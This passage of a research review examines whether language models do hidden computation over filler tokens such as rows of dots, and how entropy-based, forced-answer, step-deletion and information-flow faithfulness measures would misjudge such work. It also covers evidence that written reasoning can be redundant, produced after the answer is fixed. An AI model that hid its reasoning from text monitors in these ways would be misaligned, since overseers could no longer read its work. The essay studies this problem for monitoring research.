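Smaller models show a less regular pattern. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports how models scored on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, when spaces were added to the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 65.0% to 67.5% with 512 spaces, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 40.6% to 44.5% with 128. Gemma 3 4B fell by about three points with most of the amounts tested. Qwen 2.5 32B hardly changed with up to 1,024 spaces, but scored 17.2% with 8,192. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers to many of the questions.

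The smallest model gained the most in these tests. Greenblatt found instead that filler became more useful as models became more capable. The two sets of gains may therefore have different causes.

### Could the prompt explain the gains?

The simplest alternative explanation to hidden computation is that models respond to being told about the filler. The usual prompt describes filler tokens as giving the model "extra space to process the problem", and that wording alone could improve the answer. After a reader raised this possibility, Greenblatt varied the wording for Opus 4.5 on the competition problems.

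| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler announced but not supplied | 45.8% |
| Filler supplied but not explained | 50.4% |
| Filler supplied and described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler supplied and described as extra space | 51.1% |

The wording made almost no difference, and the filler itself accounted for nearly all of the gain.

A longer prompt might also help for some reason unrelated to the question. Putting the filler before the question instead of after it tests this, because the prompt stays the same length. Baherwani and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the word "pause" repeated many times. Filler after the question raised accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Filler before the question changed accuracy by +1.6 and −1.6 points, both within the noise. Brauer and colleagues also reported a null result for this placement.

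However, moving the filler also changes the distance between question and answer. A model might answer better after a gap for some reason other than working on the question during it, and this control could not rule that out.

Filler can also change what kind of reply a model gives. Baherwani and colleagues ran their own copy of Qwen3.5 397B, which multiplied correctly 90.6% of the time when given ten solved examples. When the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours, its accuracy fell to almost zero because it wrote very long replies instead of short answers. Mixing animal names into a number sequence had the same effect, even when the names made up only a quarter of the sequence.

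Filler could also raise a model's score without any hidden arithmetic, by making the model more likely to answer in the expected format. Qwen3.5 scored 0.0% without solved examples, whatever the filler, but 90.6% with them, so its difficulty was probably with the format and not with multiplication. Such a format effect is less of a concern in prompts with several solved examples, which show the model the format in every condition.

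In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 100 as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on nested arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%, while counting to 300 raised its accuracy on competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%. Repeating the arithmetic problem ten times raised its accuracy to 68.3%, so extra tokens after the first statement of the problem were not harmful in themselves. The model may have confused the numbers in the filler with those in the problem, but Greenblatt did not test this.

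### What the answer takes from the dots

Behavioural controls can rule out particular reactions to the prompt, but they cannot show what the filler positions contribute. Brauer and colleagues examined that contribution in DeepSeek V3, using a compressed copy that also performed better with filler.

Brauer and colleagues first examined attention on one-fact addition. The position that produces the answer gives 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler, but filler changes how it divides the rest. Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, the question receives only 3–4% at that layer, while ten dots receive 13% and a hundred receive 18%. The dots give the question 5–12% of their own attention in the middle layers, and later dots attend to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question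 to filler to answer, which replaces most of the direct route.

Adding dots inevitably takes some attention away from the question, because attention weights have to sum to one. But this dilution alone would not give ten identical dots three or four times as much attention as the question. Even so, the pattern doesn't prove that the dots relay anything useful, because some tokens, called attention sinks, absorb surplus attention without carrying information.

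The cache transplants described earlier provide the missing test. Copying cache entries from one question (the donor) to another moved the donor question's answer far up the model's ranking of next tokens, and the model output that answer in 13% of pairs. The share was 22% in pairs where the model had answered only the donor question correctly. The effect also increased with filler length.

A general effect of filler cannot produce this result. Both runs contain the same number of dots in the same format, so the length, the answer's position and the visible text do not change. The transplant changes only what the model computed at the dots, and this pushes the output towards the answer to one particular question.

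A version with the equations shows that this happens with calculations as well as recalled facts. Brauer and colleagues used 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different values for the intermediate variable, such as the 79 in the example above. After the transplant, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of pairs but became the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the changes disrupted the calculation without replacing it with the donor's.

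In the two-fact task, Brauer and colleagues found that the two numbers to be added were most readable from activations at different places in the 53-position filler. This allowed a finer test, in which they used pairs of questions that differed only in the first number and transplanted activations from different parts of the filler.

| Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer |
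|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 |
| The 12 where the first number was readable | 65 |
| The other 41 | 12 |

Copying the 12 positions had nearly the full effect, while copying the other 41 did little and never produced the donor's answer. A transplant is therefore unlikely to work just by disturbing the model, since disturbing more positions did far less. For the second number, copying 16 positions produced 85% of the full effect.

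These results are strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 works on the question over the dots and uses that work in its answer. They don't show how much of the uplift comes from this work. With the relay in place, the model may do some work at the dots that it would otherwise have done at the answer position, which would make the answer depend on the dots even if accuracy didn't improve. For the dots to explain the uplift, the model must also do something there that it could not do as well without them. The gains on the equations suggest that it does, but Brauer and colleagues do not report how much of the uplift remains after a transplant.

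### Gains without access to the question

The best evidence for a general effect comes from a different model, Qwen3 235B. Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler positions to certain parts of the prompt and left all other attention unchanged. If the gain came from processing the question at those positions, it should disappear when they cannot attend to the question.

It did not disappear. The table shows accuracy on multiplication with counting as filler and no solved examples.

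| What the filler could not attend to | No filler | Filler, normal attention | Filler, blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Everything before the filler | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Earlier filler tokens | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |

The most informative result is in the second row, where filler that could not attend to anything before it still raised accuracy by seven points. That filler could not take in any information about the numbers to be multiplied. In another run, accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with filler and normal attention, and 60.7% when the filler could not attend to anything before it.

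The figures are noisy. The third column shows three measurements of the same condition, which range from 47.2% to 50.8%. That range is larger than the drop when filler could not attend to earlier filler, which Baherwani and colleagues take as a sign that the tokens build on each other. But even with a generous allowance for noise, most of the gain remains when the filler cannot attend to the question.

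The masks are less informative for prompts with solved examples, because filler gave Qwen3 235B little gain to remove. With ten examples, the model answered 70.3% of the problems correctly without filler, 69.8% after digits of pi and 67.9% after counting. Random numbers raised accuracy by about three points, but this gain also remained when the filler could not attend to the question.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that this part of the uplift may come from a change in how the model distributes its attention or from an effect of position. It could also come from a change in answer format, since these prompts had no examples of what a reply should look like. Whatever the cause, it is not hidden reasoning about the question.

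On a different task, counting the variables in a piece of code, Baherwani and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by copying activations between runs with different filler. Animal names helped Qwen3 235B a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. Copying activations from the animal-name run into the Fibonacci run recovered over 90% of the difference at any layer up to about the 30th, 40% at layer 60 and nothing from layer 70 on.

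The high recovery in the earliest layers is less informative than it seems, because activations there represent little beyond the tokens themselves, so copying them is almost the same as swapping one list for the other. The decline in later layers suggests that by layer 70 the answer position already has whatever information it uses from the filler, but doesn't show whether that information concerns the code. A classifier trained on the filler's activations could predict the right count better after animal names than after Fibonacci numbers. This suggests that the information may concern the code, but the model doesn't necessarily use everything a classifier can find.

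### Redistributed activations

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, propose a mechanism for how meaningless tokens can improve a model's performance. They inserted a row of slashes between the system prompt and the question, then let the model write out its reasoning as usual. All six models improved on 500 math problems, by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

Their explanation starts with attention in the first layer. Suppose that $m$ slashes all have the same attention score $s$ and the same value vector $v$. If $o$ is the output of attention at some later token without the slashes, the output with them is

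$$o' = \lambda\,o + (1-\lambda)\,v, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z}{Z + m e^{s}}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the original tokens. If $Z$ is 9 and ten slashes contribute 0.1 each, $\lambda$ is 0.9. The original output shrinks by a tenth, and the slashes add a small constant push in one direction. This push is the same for every question.

According to Shi and colleagues, this spreads out the activations in the next part of the layer, so that fewer of them are close to zero. They found that near-zero activations are especially common at digits, operators and conjunctions, and they suggest that stronger activations there help the model reason. To test this, they moved near-zero activations away from zero without adding any tokens. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B rose from 72.4% to 73.4% on the mathematics problems, compared with 75.0% with slashes. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 43.0% to 45.8%,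 compared with 44.9% with slashes.

These gains are small for a test of 500 problems, where the standard error is about two points. Accuracy also fluctuated with the number of slashes, and replacing the slashes with question marks lowered Qwen 2.5 Math 7B's accuracy to 69.6%. For some comparisons, Shi and colleagues chose the length that worked best.

Even if the mechanism is real, it does not carry over easily to filler after the question. Tokens can attend only to earlier positions, so slashes before the question can change the activations at the question's digits and operators, but dots after it cannot. Any redistribution could then affect only the dots and the few tokens after them, including the answer position.

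In Shi and colleagues' experiments, placement also had the opposite effect from the one Brauer and colleagues found. Slashes helped only when placed between the instructions and the question. At the end of the input, they reduced accuracy to zero because the model kept repeating them. Shi and colleagues seem to have studied a separate effect.

Redirecting attention may not be enough to help. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment that shifted 16–24% of the attention in four small models towards tokens such as commas. Three of the models did not improve, and the net effect on the fourth was about zero. Inserting new commas did help. The paper attributes the difference to what a model computes at those tokens rather than how much attention they receive. The models were much smaller than DeepSeek V3, but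 the result is evidence against explaining the relay's benefit by a change in attention alone.

### Which explanation fits which models

Hidden computation about the question best explains DeepSeek V3's gains on addition and equations, because no other account explains why the activations at the dots steer the model towards a particular answer. The evidence for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 is somewhat weaker. They gain on the same kinds of task and have intermediate results in their activations at the dots, but Brauer and colleagues ran the transplants only on DeepSeek V3.

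The same explanation is likely for Opus 4.5, because its gains don't depend on the wording of the prompt and disappear when the filler comes before the question. Outsiders cannot inspect its activations to check this. The evidence for Opus 4.6 and the GPT models is too weak to support any explanation, because their results are null, close to the maximum or open to selection effects.

A general effect fits Qwen3 235B's results on multiplication and on Greenblatt's competition problems. On the competition problems, its accuracy rose by about four points when the prompt stated the problem five times, but by only one point, within the noise, when filler followed the problem. Opus 4.5 gained about six points from either. Qwen3 235B seems to benefit from rereading a problem but not from extra positions to work on it. Its gains on counting variables could have either cause. Format explains Qwen3.5's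 collapse after lists of words, and the small gains from slashes before a question cannot come from work on that question.

The evidence for each explanation comes mostly from different models and tasks. Brauer and colleagues transplanted the contents of filler between questions in DeepSeek V3, while Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler's attention in Qwen3 235B. Neither group ran the other's test. Running both tests on both models would show whether the models differ.

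The most useful single experiment would be to block attention from the dots to the question in DeepSeek V3 on the equations, where filler helps most, raising accuracy from 31% to 61%. If blocking lowered accuracy to 31%, the whole gain would depend on computation at the dots that uses the question. If accuracy fell only to 55%, only six of the 30 points would depend on it.

Blocking attention to the dots could also lower accuracy by disrupting a model that has learned from the solved examples to rely on them. A less disruptive test would replace the cache entries at the dots with their average over many other questions. This would keep whatever the dots contribute in every case, such as a cue about format, and remove only what is specific to the question.

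With a closed model, an experimenter could put the dots in the middle of the question, for example between "the atomic number of tungsten" and "plus the atomic number of carbon". At those positions the model could recall 74, but it could not yet add carbon's number. If filler helps because the model uses it to work on the question, dots in the middle should help more than dots at the beginning and less than dots at the end. Most general effects of a longer prompt would not produce that order.

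## What probability signals show when the work is done over filler

Transplants between questions showed that DeepSeek V3 works on the question at the positions of the dots. An observer with only the model's output probabilities cannot see that work directly, but can compute the token entropy at each dot, force an answer partway through the row, or delete some of the dots.

Almost nobody has measured these signals over filler. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), Kshitij Sachan measured the probability of the correct answer, hoping it would be less noisy than accuracy. This measure showed no benefit from filler for models in the GPT-3 family on thirteen reasoning tasks. Sachan had to use these older models because the leading models' interfaces at the time did not return log-probabilities. Brauer and colleagues measured accuracy at different filler lengths and the rank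 of particular answers after transplants, both at the answer position.

No published study seems to have tracked token entropy or the answer's probability from dot to dot in a model that benefits from filler. This would be easy with an open model, since one pass over the prompt gives the entropy at every dot. Until someone does it, we can only predict the results from the definitions of the signals and from related measurements.

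### What the dots reveal as text

Suppose someone draws a question at random from the atomic-number sums. Let $F$ be the filler string and $Z$ the two numbers the model has to recall, such as 74 and 6. Their mutual information $I(F;Z)$ is the number of bits that one reveals about the other on average:

$$I(F;Z) = H(F) - H(F \mid Z) \le H(F)$$

$$H(F) = 0 \ \text{ because the string never varies, so } \ I(F;Z) = 0$$

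With about 100 elements to choose from, $Z$ has about 13 bits of entropy. The dots reveal none of those bits, so no method that uses only the text of the dots can recover any of them.

This argument requires the string to be fixed, which it may not be when a model writes its own filler. Brauer and colleagues let Kimi K2.5 write its own dots in 1,300 attempts at the equations task. It skipped the dots in 21% of attempts, wrote the wrong number in 7% and reasoned in words in 1%. If it skips the dots more often on some questions than on others, then whether it skipped them carries information about the question, but at most 0.74 bits on average, the entropy of a 21-to-79 split.

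### Token entropy at the dots

Once a model has started a row of dots, the next dot is easy to predict. If the model gives that dot a probability of 0.999 and one other token the remaining 0.001, the entropy is 0.011 bits. Kimi K2.5's mistakes suggest that any uncertainty is at the start and end of the row, where the model has to decide whether to write dots and when to stop. The entropy in between should stay close to zero whether or not the model is working on the question.

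High entropy would not show that filler contains reasoning, either. A model can do little better than guess at random digits it hasn't seen before, so its entropy is about 3.3 bits per digit, but the digits contain no information about tungsten.

If anything, low entropy may mark the positions with the most spare capacity. This fits Pfau and colleagues' argument about strings that are easy to produce, and the smaller uplift from scrambled numbers and letters. Predictability might also partly explain why, in Baherwani and colleagues' results, random numbers lowered Qwen3 235B's accuracy without solved examples but raised it with ten. Each example contained the same random sequence, so the model could copy it. But predictability doesn't explain why counting, which is predictable from the start, helped only without examples.

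Information gain compares how predictable the reasoning is with and without the question. It should also be near zero over dots, which is correct because the question did not shape the text. But it would be just as low for any stock phrase, so it cannot distinguish dots that carry hidden computation from dots that carry none.

### Filtering out low-entropy tokens

Some methods treat low entropy as a reason to ignore a token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* does so in the first step of its detector. For each sentence, it keeps only the tokens whose entropy is at or above a chosen quantile of the entropies in that sentence:

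$$\mathcal{C}_t = \{\, o_{t,\mu} \;:\; H_{t,\mu} \ge Q_\rho(H_{t,1}, \ldots, H_{t,L_t}) \,\}$$

Here $o_{t,\mu}$ is token $\mu$ of sentence $t$, $H_{t,\mu}$ is its entropy, $L_t$ is the sentence's length and $\rho$ sets the quantile. The paper's reason is that uncertain tokens are more likely to take part in the reasoning.

The filter would tend to discard the positions where the work happens whenever dots and words share a sentence. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.5 and a sentence has 20 ordinary words followed by 20 dots, the filter would keep most of the words and drop nearly all the dots, although the dots may be where the model recalls 74. With the same $\rho$, if a sentence has only dots, the filter compares them with each other and keeps at least half.

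The detector's next two steps would not recover much. It first replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and later predictions change. Replacing one dot should change very little. The detector then rescales these scores within the sentence, so tiny differences would decide which dots it keeps.

Finally, it traces which internal features led to the token after the last selected position. After a dot, that token is usually another dot, so the traced circuit would mostly explain why the model predicted a dot. A feature that stores 74 for use thirty positions later would contribute little to that prediction.

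Nobody has run this detector on filler, and its good results on readable reasoning remain valid. The paper's tests suggest, though, that entropy is a poor way to identify which tokens matter. When the detector selected tokens by entropy alone, its accuracy fell by 2 to 19 percentage points across the four datasets. Tracing every token would avoid this problem, but an earlier circuit-based method that does so ran out of memory on two of those datasets.

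### What the full logits may leak

The full set of logits at a filler dot can contain much more information than the dot itself. DeepSeek V3 rescales its top-layer vector of 7,168 numbers, then applies a fixed linear map to compute about 129,000 logits. Because there are far more equations than unknowns, someone who knew the map and had precise logits could normally solve for the whole rescaled vector.

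For example, the model might give the next dot a probability of 0.999 both after a question about tungsten and after one about iron. The second most likely token, with a probability of 0.0004, might be "74" after the tungsten question and "26" after the iron question. The visible token and the entropy would be the same in both cases, but the logits would show which element the model had looked up.

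It is uncertain whether this happens in large models, because they can work without keeping such numbers in the top layer. Later positions read keys and values, which each layer computes from the vector it receives, so nothing the last layer adds at a dot can reach the answer. The model could therefore overwrite 74 in that layer without affecting the answer.

The best evidence for a leak still comes from the small model Bharadwaj studied. In its last layer, a number often ranked just below the dot, perhaps only because the model was trained on written solutions. In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues could read the first number best at layer 50 and the second at layer 51, about ten layers before the output. They compared number tokens only with each other, so their results don't show how far below the dot a number would rank in the model's actual predictions.

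Outsiders usually see only part of the probability distribution. According to *Certain but not Probable* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. The paper treats all other tokens as one, which it notes slightly underestimates the entropy. The error would be negligible at a dot. If the missing tokens had a combined probability of 0.0001, they could add at most 0.0017 bits. The cut-off matters much more for detecting a leak, because "74" would have to rank among the top 20, and other punctuation might take most of those places.

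### Forced answers along the row

Work done over filler shows up in forced answers. Suppose the model gives the answer 80 a probability of 0.20 when it has to answer at once, 0.24 after 10 dots, 0.31 after 25 and 0.38 after 50. These numbers are invented, but measured accuracy follows a similar pattern. Brauer and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the amount of filler, levels off, and then falls at very long lengths. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a smooth increase for closed models.

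This rise would make several signals misleading. In answer tracing, growing support for the final answer counts as a sign of faithful reasoning, so the row of dots would score well. The entropy of sampled answers would probably fall as one answer became more likely, so the row could also pass Zhao's test, which requires that a chain never become less certain.

The commitment point would also mislead. Counting as filler changed 135 of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right. In each case, the forced answer must have become correct at some point during the count. A rule that treats only the steps after that point as performance would classify the numbers before it as genuine reasoning.

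A probability can rise because the text supplies something the model can use, such as a written 74, or because the model processes the question further while the text supplies nothing. A rise alone therefore doesn't show that the text contributed to the answer. A perfect reasoner who knew chemistry would not change its mind about the sum after seeing a dot, but a model's probability can change because the model does only a limited amount of work at each position.

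A rise in the answer's probability still shows that the model had not settled on its answer at the start. If the text is plainly uninformative, a rise also shows that something other than its content helped, which is how researchers discovered uplift. But the rise doesn't show that the model worked on the question while processing the dots, because a general effect of longer prompts could produce the same curve.

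### Splitting the gain

Comparing written reasoning with filler of the same length separates these two reasons. Let $q$ be the question and $a$ the answer. The gain from writing is then the sum of a part that comes from room to compute and a part that comes from the content of the text:

$$P(a \mid q, \text{text}) - P(a \mid q) = \underbrace{P(a \mid q, \text{filler}) - P(a \mid q)}_{\text{room}} + \underbrace{P(a \mid q, \text{text}) - P(a \mid q, \text{filler})}_{\text{content}}$$

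In the tungsten example, written reasoning raised the probability of 80 from 0.20 to 0.98. If filler of the same length raises it to 0.38, the extra room for computation accounts for 0.18 of the gain and the content of the reasoning accounts for the other 0.60.

Average accuracy can be split the same way. On 2SUM-Transform, the counting task with disguised numbers, Pfau and colleagues' models reached 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a chain of thought. Filler alone therefore raised accuracy by 14.9 points, or 91% of the 16.4-point gain with a chain of thought.

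For the large models in the table below, the share is a lower bound because it assumes that written reasoning would bring the model to 100%, the largest possible gain. The last row comes from the 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues, in which filler did not help.

| Task and model | At once | Filler | Written reasoning | Share from room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2SUM-Transform, small models | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 91% |
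| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% | at most 100% | at least 43% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% | at most 100% | at least 4% |
| Algebra word problems, 2023 assistant model | 28% | about 28% | 43% | about 0% |

The share of the gain that comes from room depends on the task, so the 91% should not be read as typical of written reasoning. Pfau and colleagues also trained the immediate-answer model separately from the one that used filler and a chain of thought. Training the immediate-answer model on a mixture that included chains of thought made it worse, so matching the training more closely would probably have raised the share slightly. If that model had scored 75%, for example, room would have provided 93% of the gain.

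A more important problem is that the filler in this task repeated the disguised numbers. The model therefore processed them again after it had learned how to decode them, and some of the 14.9 points may come from this repetition rather than from the extra positions.

Even a perfect measurement would show only what room can provide by itself. A model that scores 93.6% with filler may still use the written numbers when it has them, so the 91% doesn't mean that 91% of the work in a written solution is hidden. A large content part also doesn't prove that the text is faithful, since a misleading argument can change an answer too.

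### Equal-length filler as a control

The split also depends on the filler. On the equations, the room part for Kimi K2.5 is 10.5 points when it writes 25 dots and 17.1 points when it counts to 25. "Equal length" is ambiguous here because, in these experiments, a number such as "5" takes two tokens and a dot takes one.

Fillers with the same number of tokens can still affect performance differently. Baherwani and colleagues tested one filler with 50 tokens of animal names followed by 50 tokens of Fibonacci numbers, and another made from the same material with the numbers first. On the task of counting variables in code, the first filler gave Qwen3 235B most of the gain it got from animal names alone, while the second did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

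The part of the gain credited to room can even be negative. Lists of animals or fruits lowered Qwen3.5 397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to almost zero. If such a list were the control, the part credited to content would be larger than the whole gain from writing. A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens, and matching them with thousands of dots can hurt performance, so the comparison would understate how much room the written text provides.

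In some ways, filler probably overstates how much hidden work a model can do while writing ordinary text, because predicting words may leave less capacity for that work than predicting dots. The part of the uplift credited to extra room also includes any general effect of adding tokens, so Baherwani and colleagues don't attribute the uplift to extra computation alone.

Repeating the question is a reasonable second control because it adds no information about the answer but uses relevant words in a natural format. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* finds that repeats usually work at least as well as filler and are more reliable for weaker models. Written reasoning also often restates the question, and a control made of dots would count any benefit from that restatement as an effect of content. The split is more credible when several controls give similar results, and a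 range is better when they disagree, as they do for Kimi K2.5.

### Deleting dots

Step removal gives very different scores depending on what counts as a step. In the tungsten example, the last 25 dots raised the probability of 80 by 0.07, or about 0.003 each. If each of the 50 dots counts as a step, deleting one should therefore give an average score of about 0.003. If the whole row counts as one step, deleting it lowers the probability from 0.38 to 0.20, for a score of 0.18.

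The three-step written solution to the same question scored only about 0.03 because its last step repeated the numbers from the first two. If a high score means faithful reasoning, as in the original reading, the row of dots taken as one step would look more faithful than a genuine solution. The dots would also look more faithful under the reversed reading, which fitted the human labels better, but only when each dot counts as a step.

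Both errors occur because deleting a step removes its words and its token positions together, so the score combines the effect of the content with the effect of the extra room for computation. Replacing the step with filler would remove only the words. For a row of dots, this replacement changes nothing, so the score would correctly be zero. For written reasoning, the result would depend on the choice of filler, as it does in the split.

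### Information flow through a row of dots

Jia and colleagues define reasoning as faithful when information goes from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$, and unfaithful when some of it bypasses the chain. When the chain consists of filler tokens, information from the question passes through the chain's positions but not through its words, so whether a measure classifies the reasoning as faithful depends on how it treats those positions.

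| Measure | Definition | Faithful if | Expected with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $H_r(A \mid C)$ | Low | High |
| Direct effect (KL) | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P,C) \,\Vert\, p(A \mid C)\bigr)$ | Low | Low |
| Necessity (KL) | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P,C) \,\Vert\, p(A \mid P)\bigr)$ | High | High |
| Direct effect (gradient) | $\sum_{t \in P} g_t \,/\, \sum_t g_t$ | Low | High |
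| Necessity (gradient) | $\sum_{t \in C} g_t \,/\, \sum_t g_t$ | High | Unclear |

In the table, $p$ is the model under study and $r$ is a separate reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $g_t$ measures how sensitive the answer's loss is to a small change in token $t$. The last column is inferred from the definitions, because Jia and colleagues did not test filler.

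Sufficiency is the simplest case. A reference model that sees the chain without the question gets no information from 50 dots, so its predictions stay spread across the possible answers and the dots fail the test.

The two KL measures would wrongly suggest that the reasoning is faithful. To estimate $p(A \mid C)$, Jia and colleagues stop the answer positions from attending to the prompt, but the chain positions can still attend to it, so the dots keep any information they took from the question. Suppose that blocking the prompt lowers the probability of 80 only from 0.38 to 0.34, because the dots already carry most of what the answer needs. Counting only "80" and "anything else", the direct effect is then about 0.005 bits. If blocking the dots instead lowers the probability to 0.20, the necessity is about 0.12 bits. The small direct effect and the larger necessity would both count as evidence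 of faithful reasoning, and the scores would improve as the dots relayed more of the question.

Jia and colleagues' underlying definition does not make this mistake. It calls a chain complete if the prompt holds no further information about the answer once the chain is known, so that $I(P;A \mid C)$ is about zero. When the chain is always the same row of dots, knowing it doesn't help:

$$I(P;A \mid C) = I(P;A)$$

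When the model does its work over filler, none of the information about the question in its answer comes through the text of the chain, so the chain is as incomplete as it can be. The attention mask causes the error because it treats the activations at the chain's positions as part of the text.

The actual scores in DeepSeek V3 would be less clear-cut, because the answer position gives most of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, which are also part of the prompt. Blocking attention to them could change the answer for reasons unrelated to tungsten and raise the measured direct effect.

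The gradient measures handle the relay better. A gradient follows every path through the activations, so the influence of the word "tungsten" counts towards the prompt even if it reaches the answer through the dots. But the gradient doesn't follow the choice of words in the chain, because the text is fixed when the gradient is computed. If the model writes "74" and reads it back, the influence of "74" counts towards the chain. The gradient direct effect therefore nearly separates information carried by activations from information carried by tokens.

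The separation isn't perfect, because the measures add up sensitivities over all tokens. A hundred dots with small values can still make up a large share of the total, and lengthening the row could raise the necessity score. The results are easier to interpret when the chains being compared are the same length. Jia and colleagues prefer the gradient measures for a different reason, which is that the KL measures are unreliable at low entropy.

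In another test, they trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with a hint, then changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the chain of thought and compared how far the answer shifted. The score runs from −1, if only the prompt affects the answer, to 1, if only the chain of thought does. In the tungsten example, a tester would change 74 to 73 in the written reasoning and see whether the answer moved towards 79. A row of dots contains no number to change, so only changes to the prompt could have an effect, and the score would be −1.

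When Jia and colleagues use the mask in training, it blocks the path from prompt to answer during updates. This encourages the model to pass information through the chain, but doesn't require it to do so in words. In their experiments, the trained models mentioned the hint more often, and a model that had learned to hard-code the answers to visible tests said so more often in its reasoning. These models were writing ordinary prose, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a chain that carried no content.

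A stricter mask would also stop the chain's positions from attending to the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues applied this kind of block to filler in Qwen3 235B. Most of the gain remained, so that part could not have come from filler positions relaying information from the prompt. With written reasoning, the stricter mask would remove a 74 that existed only in the activations, but the answer could still use a written "74".

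## Can readable reasoning serve as filler?

A developer could easily notice a row of dots in a model's output and ask what it was for. Fluent text that doesn't describe the model's computation would be much harder to spot, because it looks like ordinary reasoning.

Such text can arise in two ways. A model may already have its answer, which makes the text that follows redundant. Or it may still be computing the answer in its activations while the words only provide positions for that computation, in which case the readable text serves as filler. If a model gives 80 a probability of 0.98 before it writes anything and then explains the sum of the two atomic numbers, the explanation is redundant. If the probability climbs from 0.20 to 0.98 while the model writes a paragraph about the history of light bulbs, the paragraph is filler.

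Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can expose redundant text, because the answer's probability stays flat while the model writes that text. But the probability rises during both text used as filler and genuine reasoning, so a rise doesn't distinguish between them.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for redundant text in the reasoning of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They cut off each chain of thought at many points and tried three ways of predicting the model's final answer from the text so far.

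The first was a probe trained on the activations. A probe that used a single position did little better than chance, so they trained one that weighs the activations at all positions up to the cut. The second was the forced answer, taken from the model's probabilities for the options A to D. The third was a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning and named the answer the model had reached, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't yet show one.

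The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Boppana and colleagues then compared how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. Suppose that accuracy under forced answering rises steadily from 90% to 98%, while the monitor's rises from 40% to 95%. The slopes are 0.08 and 0.55, a gap of 0.47. A large gap means that the model could already give the answer before its text revealed it.

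| Gap in rates | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's answer was mostly available at the start, while on GPQA-Diamond all three methods began near chance and improved together. GPT-OSS shows a smaller difference, with a gap on the hard questions about half as large as on the easy ones. The measure also does not capture a constant lead, so if forced answers stayed ten points ahead of the monitor throughout, the gap in rates would be zero.

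One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% from the first step, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

Much of this text can be dropped without harm. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's answer. They report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Their individual settings for DeepSeek-R1 give slightly different figures, saving 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond, each at 97% of the original performance.

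Larger models reached their answers earlier in their reasoning. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the smallest began near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of its reasoning, while the largest reached high accuracy almost immediately. A larger model can answer more questions without reasoning, so for a fixed set of questions, the share of redundant reasoning text should grow as models improve.

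DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps in the traces where the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in the others. This supports the view that such moments tend to reflect real uncertainty. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence is much stronger than these figures support.

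### Where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded questions that need no reasoning, which might seem to be the only ones the MMLU result concerns. They kept only traces in which the model got its answer from the reasoning, dropping any where it was right without reasoning or where its confidence rose by less than 0.5. They then made the model answer after every sentence.

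Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. For GPT-OSS 20B on competition-style mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of its tokens and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. So even when a model needs to write to find its answer, much of what it writes may come after the answer is available.

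To check this, they raised or lowered numbers by at most five in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

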